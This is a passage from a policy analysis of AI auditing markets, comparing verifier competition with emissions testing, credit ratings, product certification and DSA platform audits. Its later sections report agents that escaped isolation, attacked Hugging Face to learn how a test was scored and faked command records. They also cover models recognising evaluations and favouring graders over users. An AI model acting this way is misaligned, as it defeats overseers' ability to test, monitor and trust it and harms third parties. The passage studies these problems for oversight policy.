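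The developer that bears a tenth of the damage would choose the strict verifier only if a better reputation with customers and insurers brought it more than $64 million in extra sales or insurance savings. Bova and colleagues also say that companies may pay more for a prestigious auditor. In their model, good auditing becomes normal once it is as profitable as bad auditing.

Reputation is also a reason to agree with Fathom that competition suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. A developer that volunteers for an audit wants something from the result, perhaps an insurer's approval, and the insurer may care how good the audit was. A developer that buys an audit only because the law requires it has no such reason to pay for quality.

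In theory, competition between rating agencies can sometimes work better than a monopoly, even in Bolton and colleagues' model, whose other results count against competition. They found conditions under which a single agency would inflate its ratings but two competing agencies would tell the truth, because each had less to gain from lying. The market was then better off with two agencies, although shopping for ratings still did some damage. This could happen only if few investors were trusting.

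Scholl's thesis is much stronger if it means that lenient auditors win business where standards are vague, inspections are rare and developers bear little of the damage. Those conditions are fairly common in a new industry, and they are hardest to change for the risks that worry people most.

### Why rare catastrophes are different

Reputation works when bad auditors have visibly bad records. Suppose one in ten systems passed by a lenient auditor later fails, compared with one in twenty passed by a strict auditor. After each has passed 20 systems, the lenient auditor has only a 12% chance of having no failures and the strict one has a 36% chance, so customers would begin to notice a difference.

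Now suppose the failures are catastrophes, with a chance of one in 1,000 after a lenient audit and one in 2,000 after a strict one. After 20 audits, the lenient verifier has a 98% chance of having no catastrophes on its record, and the strict verifier has a 99% chance. Customers could learn almost nothing from these records, even though the risk is twice as high after a lenient audit. Bolton and colleagues similarly conclude that rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when failures are unlikely, because the danger to their reputation is then small.

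Liability is also a weaker incentive, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage and the developer is worth $100 billion, cutting the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 is worth $250 million to society but at most $50 million to the developer. The strict audit in the first example cost an extra $104 million, so the developer would turn it down.

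The verifier's expected penalty is even smaller relative to its gain. If only a catastrophe could expose a lenient audit, a verifier with a $50 million licence would face an expected penalty of $50,000 for an audit that earned it an extra $10 million. The licence would have to be worth $10 billion to deter the verifier. A licensing agency that waits for accidents therefore gives verifiers almost no reason to be strict where the stakes are highest. It would have to check the audits directly, by repeating some of them or by giving verifiers systems with known faults to see who finds them.

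## What competition did to auditors in other industries

New York State licenses the private inspectors who test cars for pollution at garages, and it also checks their work directly. The state sets the standard, and drivers choose which garage to pay. In 2010 state officials made nearly 7,000 inspections, some of them undercover, and visited every garage at least once. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. If licences and regular inspections were enough to stop auditor shopping, it should be hard to find among these garages.

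### Emissions tests in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used the records of 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 to check whether stations with more rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, passed a larger share of cars. About 93% of cars passed overall. After allowing for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, the pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each extra rival. That is a small effect, equal to a little more than one in every hundred failures becoming a pass, but the first rival seemed to have about three times the average effect.

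The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. Most of them also repair cars, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year. A pass is therefore one of the few things a station can offer to keep a customer.

Stations in crowded areas might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues made further comparisons. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police forces and electricity companies, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours. Rivals also did not affect results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations. New stations reacted most, with each extra rival associated with 0.22 points on top of the effect for established ones. This is a bad sign for AI auditing, where nearly every auditor would be new.

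The effect also depended on how easy the test was to fake. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older cars. At the same stations, competition raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the rate for the newer ones. This counts against Scholl's "always", because a better test appears to have limited leniency where licences and yearly inspections had not.

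Bennett and colleagues say that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. They also measured only part of the problem. Earlier studies of an older test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A station with no rival within two blocks may still have one a mile away, and even with no rivals at all, it would still want its customers' repair work.

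A small average effect can still do a lot of harm if the wrongly passed cases are the worst ones. Bennett and colleagues estimated that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all car emissions, so those passes could have added as much pollution as a million ordinary cars. With AI, auditors' average leniency would matter less than how they treated the few most dangerous models.

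Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that competition deters corporate misconduct, partly because companies that misbehave later lose ground in their markets. That effect was significant only where companies faced competitive pressure. Customers have good reason to leave a company that cheats them. But a driver has little reason to leave an emissions tester that passes his dirty car, because he gets the result he paid for and other people breathe the fumes.

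### Credit ratings and the growth of Fitch

Credit rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, they switched to charging the companies that issue bonds. By early 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or about $212,500 on an issue of $500 million, and would discuss other terms with frequent customers.

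A company issuing ordinary bonds could not easily shop for a rating, because S&P and its main rival, Moody's, rated nearly all taxable US corporate bonds whether or not the company paid. Banks selling securities built from mortgages had more control, because the agencies couldn't rate these securities without private data that a bank could withhold. In this market, the agencies gave top grades to securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. AI audits resemble the market for mortgage securities, since a verifier can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

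Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied ordinary corporate bonds between 1995 and 2006, when Fitch was growing quickly as a third agency alongside S&P and Moody's. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries to see how the other two agencies responded.

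Where the rating agency Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a credit rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. With stricter statistical controls, the figure was one in nine. The effect was stronger for companies with more debt, which gain most from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch was strong. In one calculation, where Fitch was weak, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment") grades, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch was strong.

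Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found few signs of this. Fitch's share was largely unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing, and companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share. But when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, retested whether Fitch's growth had inflated ratings, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no evidence that it had. The New York evidence is stronger because it compares easy and hard tests at the same stations.

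*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's rated governments' debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that competition reduced the future profits an agency would lose by damaging its reputation, much as it reduces the value of a verifier's licence. They contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, for whom other researchers found that competition had good effects. Investors pay analysts indirectly and can check a forecast within months, whereas a bond may not fall due for 10 or 20 years after its first rating.

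### A stricter rival

Raymond McDaniel of Moody's warned US regulators in 2002 that new agencies had tended to attract customers by offering higher ratings. Moody's had an obvious interest in saying so, and S&P had by then done the opposite as a new entrant in another market. A.M. Best, founded in 1899, had for decades been almost the only agency rating the financial strength of US insurers. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It gave full ratings to 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and to more than 250 by the end of the decade.

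*Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) used insurers' accounts and 217 insurer failures from 1989 to 2000 to estimate each insurer's chance of failing within a year. Up to 1998, the average insurer that asked S&P for a rating was 56% less likely to fail than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best. Yet the two agencies' average ratings were very similar, so S&P required a lower chance of failure for the same grade. When both agencies rated the same insurer, S&P gave the same rating 58% of the time, a lower one 38% of the time and a higher one only 4% of the time.

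Insurers paid for this harsher judgement because A.M. Best's grades were so broad that a strong insurer could get the same grade as a weak one. A second rating could show the difference. Some customers cared about this, especially companies buying large policies through brokers. Those brokers often refused to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best graded below A−. Homeowners and drivers cared less because state funds protect them if their insurer fails. A.M. Best responded by giving out more information, and in 1992 it split two of its grades.

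This is good evidence against "always". It also fits a theoretical paper, *Competition and Misconduct*, which finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche. But almost all of these insurers bought S&P's rating in addition to A.M. Best's, so a disappointing S&P result did not leave them unrated. A developer that needs only one certificate has no such reason to hire a second, stricter verifier, and if all certificates show only a pass, customers can't see that one was harder to earn. Fathom's market could reproduce the insurance result if verifiers published graded results and insurers or large customers considered who issued them.

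S&P was also one of the two agencies whose bond ratings seem to have slipped as Fitch grew, and the periods overlap. That S&P was strict in one market while perhaps being more lenient in the other suggests that the incentives in each market mattered more than the company's culture. The difference in insurers' average quality had also faded by 2000, as S&P's business grew.

A government would not necessarily be stricter than a private auditor. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) found in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* that the rating agency A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes better than US regulators' capital rules did, and that its monitoring led insurers to manage the risk better.

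### Underwriters Laboratories

Manufacturers also choose and pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested and certified products for more than a century. The engineer William Henry Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who feared that electrical equipment would burn down buildings they had insured. The evidence that UL is strict comes from its history, not from a statistical comparison like the ones above.

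UL had several reasons not to be lenient. Its early backers paid for fire damage, so they lost money if it passed a dangerous product. Building inspectors and large retailers came to expect a safety mark from a laboratory they recognised. UL has thousands of clients and does not depend on any one of them. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that a product still matches the sample that passed. Investigators can often trace a fire to the product that started it.

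UL had little competition in the United States for much of the twentieth century, so its early record is better evidence about the client-pays model than about competition. It faced more rivals after 1988, when the federal workplace safety agency set up a programme to recognise other laboratories. Those rivals now advertise faster service, which is the kind of competition Scholl fears. But they generally have to test against the same published standards, many of which UL's own organisation wrote, and the agency audits the laboratories. They can therefore compete on speed and price but have much less freedom to decide what counts as safe.

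Fathom's scheme is supposed to work in roughly this way, but UL's standards are far more exact than the "acceptable mitigation of risk" in California's 2025 bill. They specify, for example, the temperature a part may reach and how long it must withstand a given voltage. Even precise standards don't stop a dishonest client. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a circuit breaker manufacturer, disclosed that the company had obtained UL's approval for many of its products through deceptive practices.

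### Enron and the reform of company audits

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the following year.

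In theory, Andersen had strong reason to be strict with Enron, because it had thousands of other clients and a reputation worth far more than Enron's fees. But the partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that one client. Competition between audit firms may have made them more anxious to keep it, although they would have had a conflict of interest even without rivals.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors had largely policed themselves until then, but the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish them. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays for its own audit. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after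 five years.

PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The rate for the four largest firms was 20%. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these figures overstate the problem in ordinary ones, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, the figures show that inspectors can find weak audits without waiting for a scandal like Enron. There were no comparable inspections before the 2002 reforms, so we can't tell from these figures what the reforms achieved.

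The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, could itself be abolished. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have done so and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the final law left the board in place.

### The first audits of large online platforms

The closest comparison to AI audits is the audits required by the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. These auditors must assess complicated software systems and the risks those systems create for the public, often without settled tests. Three of the world's largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in late 2024.

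The exception that attracted the most attention was the social network X, which had hired FTI Consulting. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that FTI was the only auditor to find that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, partly on the grounds that the European Commission was still investigating and might disagree. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld judgement. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to do so on many matters under investigation. This looks very much like auditor shopping, but it is a single case, and a company may change auditors for other reasons.

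The other platforms' behaviour fits Scholl's thesis less well. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that 84% of the first audits reached a negative overall opinion, as did 19 of the 23 in the second year. KPMG is one of the auditors, but the reports are public, so anyone can check the count. Paid auditors were therefore willing to say publicly that most of their clients had broken the law in some respect. Yet only two of the 19 platforms in the first round, X and AliExpress, changed auditors.

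Auditors' negative verdicts were mostly about fairly specific duties. The duty platforms failed most often in the second year, with 43% of reports negative, was to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal. Auditors were much more lenient about the vaguer duty to deal with risks to society, and only X received a negative verdict on it in the first year.

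Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* describes how auditors avoided the harder questions. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the European Commission was investigating them, although the Commission's rules for these audits call for a conclusion on each obligation. Under its contract, EY would not interpret the law, so where the Digital Services Act was vague, it relied on definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint, for example, as one made within 72 hours. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms, which are a main source of the risks that the Act is meant to control.

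Competition explains at most part of this caution. The firms followed a common policy through their industry group. Albert thinks they did so partly because they feared being sued if the Commission later disagreed with them. A single auditor with the same fear might have been just as cautious. But because X could choose its auditor, it could replace the one firm that had not been cautious.

Auditors gave negative verdicts on 11% of individual obligations in the first year and 6% in the second. Either the platforms had improved or the auditors had become more lenient, and the reports alone aren't enough to tell which.

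### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | Paying clients | Can outsiders detect failure? | How common is failure? | Who is harmed? | Is there a settled standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Millions of drivers | Yes, by testing the car again | Common | People who breathe the air | Yes |
| Bond ratings | Thousands of companies | Yes, but often years later | About 1% of companies default within three years | Investors | Each agency has its own |
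| Insurer ratings | Hundreds of insurers or more | Yes, when an insurer fails | About 1% of insurers fail each year | Policyholders | Each agency has its own |
| Product testing | Thousands of manufacturers | Usually | Fairly common | Users and their insurers | Yes, in detail |
| Company accounts | Thousands of companies | Sometimes, after a collapse | Uncommon | Investors and staff | Yes, in detail |
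| Large platforms | About two dozen services | Only for the simpler duties | Disputed | Users and the public | Only for the simpler duties |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Partly | Incidents have occurred; catastrophes would be rare | Potentially anyone | Not yet |

An AI auditor would be in a weaker position than UL because it would have so few frontier developers to serve. But having many clients is not enough to protect an auditor. A New York garage could easily withstand losing one driver, but it might lose many if it became known for failing cars at inspection.

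A government could check some of an AI auditor's work. It could repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, much as New York could retest a car. It is much harder to check a judgement that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, so an auditor could make that judgement generously with little risk of being contradicted.

Catastrophes would be too rare to show which auditors are lenient, but smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are already happening. If developers had to report all such incidents, regulators could begin to compare auditors' records. However, an auditor whose clients have few small accidents may be no better at preventing large ones.

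Strict auditors did best where the people at risk, or their insurers, could reward strictness. Corporate insurance buyers could favour an insurer with a good S&P rating, and fire insurers could press for UL's mark. People breathing New York's air had no such influence, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not have any either.

Of these differences, governments can do most about the lack of **settled standards**, but probably only for some risks. Regulators could write UL-style tests for how a developer protects its models from theft or how quickly it reports an incident, but nobody yet knows how to write one for loss of control over an AI system. Platform auditors similarly lacked tests for risks to society, and most of them instead checked whether the company had followed its own procedures.

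## What AI auditors can find out, and on whose terms

An auditor that has no wish to please its client can still pass a dangerous system, for reasons that a ban on auditor shopping would not fix. The developer may withhold important records, nobody may yet know how to test for the danger, or the auditor may have too few people to read what it receives.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can rule out, and someone who sees only the word "passed" can't tell which kind took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. AVERI launched with this framework. Its contributors came from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, although they did not have to agree with all of it.

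| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the developer provides | Mainly what a particular system is like, if the developer's information is accurate | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the developer's own statements | How the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
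| 3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | No |
| 4 | Enough evidence to test the developer's honesty | That the developer has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The auditor needs more access at each level. It may have to interview staff and examine the inside of a model, the training process, the company's use of computing power and the records of its decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

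The time an audit needs also depends on how quickly its findings go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, in depth. They would look again after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks would run continuously on whatever changes fastest. A certificate valid for a fixed year would not fit this scheme, however strict the verifier.

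If the best audits now reach only the first level, no developer can yet buy an audit that rules out deception by the developer. This seriously limits any market in verification, and would do so even if every verifier were scrupulous.

The framework also warns against testing one model in isolation and treating the result as a judgement on the whole company. A model can do harm without being on sale. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, about 95% of the AI agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

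### What METR could learn in six days

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of what an outside investigator can and can't do inside a frontier developer.

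Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but METR pointed out gaps in the data in its early drafts and OpenAI twice invited the team back, so they spent six days there. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. If METR had stopped after the planned two days, it would have seen about a fifth of these transcripts.

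The team also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At a cautious average of two million tokens per transcript, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute in ordinary working hours would need about 65 years to read them all.

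METR therefore had an AI model do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit tenfold so they could finish in time. A commercial auditor on a fixed fee might have to pay such a bill itself, which would give it a reason to read less.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made malicious acts look more innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies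 in the analysis but could not rule them out. An auditor could use another company's model instead, if the developer were willing to let a rival's model read its records.

Many important questions lay outside the agreed scope. METR did not assess:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents had compromised the security of the systems they entered;
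- whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also chose the dates, which ended on 13 July, although agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after that. The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

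Even within that scope, the records were imperfect. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their commands. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could have missed subtler ones.

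METR published these limits at length, which a pass mark could not do, so a careful reader of the report should not be falsely reassured.

METR was just as open about its own incentives. It took no payment, but it relies on good relations with the companies it studies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. No rival was offering OpenAI a quicker or cheaper investigation, but even without competition, an auditor can feel pressure to keep a developer's goodwill whenever the developer is free to refuse access.

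### Are there safety claims to verify?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, doubts that outsiders should focus on verification at present. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. If a developer said that its monitoring makes serious misbehaviour unlikely, for example, an auditor would need to know which behaviour, how unlikely, and over what period. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

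Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists, who propose explanations, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Publication would also let people judge the investigators. If a report contains only a verdict, Cotra argues, people can't easily tell whether the work was good, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Publishing the evidence would partly answer Scholl, because it would help strict auditors earn a better reputation than lax ones.

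Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims that the developer makes. Apollo's current work at OpenAI tests four such claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are much more precise than a general promise of safety, and a developer that agrees to have them tested risks the evaluator reporting that one of them is false.

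The two approaches may suit different stages. Apollo Research's approach requires a developer willing to commit to clear claims, and someone has to notice what those claims leave out. Cotra's approach lets investigators follow the evidence, but it may never produce the yes-or-no answer that a licensing law or an insurer would need. Her objection is a bigger problem for IVOs than for investigators like METR, because vague standards leave room for auditor shopping. The objection applies mainly to loss of control, however.

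### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with testing a model is that, unlike a car in a crash test, it can recognise the test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, "evaluation awareness", among the reasons why tests of a finished model are insufficient. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its joint work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Apollo Research and OpenAI have also found that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what the user has asked for.

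Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in situations like those trials. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, that is already a weak guarantee, because it allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Now suppose the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless. The auditor can learn about its ordinary behaviour from only the other 100, and the limit rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. The auditor usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognised, so it can't correct for this.

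The Hugging Face agents were a real example of AI systems preparing evidence for an examiner. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and some learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR saw nothing to suggest that the agents meant to deceive human investigators, but the faked commands still ended up in the evidence.

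More access helps here, because an assessor inside the company can study what models do in daily work, when they are less likely to detect a test, and can compare versions from different stages of training. Evaluators have also piloted double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the test questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's inner workings. This protects the developer's secrets and prevents the developer from training the model on the questions, which could make the model look better than it is, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested.

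### A small pool of assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR tested DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without the companies' involvement. Such testing avoids the developer's terms, but the tester learns nothing about how the company trained or guarded the model.

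Auditors' access to closed models improved greatly during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. From August, METR staff worked inside Anthropic. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying so, since it wants to work inside developers as an embedded evaluator. But an auditor who tested only finished products might never have examined the model that did most of the damage.

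The small size of embedded teams reflects the shortage of skilled people that Irwin described. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors, so two competing developers now depend on the same small nonprofit for some of their most important outside checks.

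Large commercial firms could expand the pool of auditors. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could greatly ease the shortage, but the companies that auditors are meant to check would then have funded much of the profession's early growth. Accenture's wider business is also helping other companies use AI.

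### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest evidence from frontier AI comes from the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out most of the terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessors? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
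| Assessors | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes none |
| Access | Much like an employee's for METR, less for the others | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Redactions | Can require narrow ones in METR's reports | Can remove confidential information |
| Delay or veto | No veto over METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

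Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is harder to reconcile with that standard than METR is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better than having the client pay.

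Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority, because a bank does not invite its examiners and can't send them away. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block publication. The company can still decide how much of the evidence the public sees, as METR's first results showed.

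On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR disclosed in the opening note of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and perhaps even a safety concern, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid. Anthropic's October announcement described a narrow power to redact, but this assessment had begun in August under terms that let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public.

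METR had negotiated a right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it was free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So although Anthropic had chosen METR and could redact its evidence, METR still publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on an important point.

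OpenAI's terms are tighter. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

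Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI will not confirm this and the assessors cannot access the logs, they can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits their conclusions. However, OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

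The four assessors also have rather different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a firm is not an ideal auditor of a client that has tried to buy it. Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but insists that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

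### What the pilots can tell us about competition

The pilots show that audits can be hurried and incomplete even when auditors aren't competing for paid work. OpenAI planned two days for the Hugging Face investigation, and both developers decided which outsiders to let in and how much they could see. METR charged nothing and had no competitor for the work. Its difficulties came from depending on the developer's permission. A legal right of access could reduce that dependence, but a ban on competition would not.

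They also give some reason to expect good work from assessors that a developer has chosen. METR and Apollo Research bargained for the right to describe their own limits, and METR used it. A verifier competing on speed might press less hard for that right, since every argument about access or redaction delays the audit. Licensing rules could make the right compulsory, so that no verifier could gain a client by giving it up.

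But the pilots can't show how auditors would behave in a competitive market. None of these assessors issues a certificate that a developer needs to release a model or defend itself in court. METR does not need the developers' fees, and its influence depends largely on its reputation among other researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI invited assessors at a time of public alarm, when they had more to gain from a respected assessor than from a quick result. A developer legally required to buy an audit every year, long after the alarm had faded, might choose its auditor very differently.

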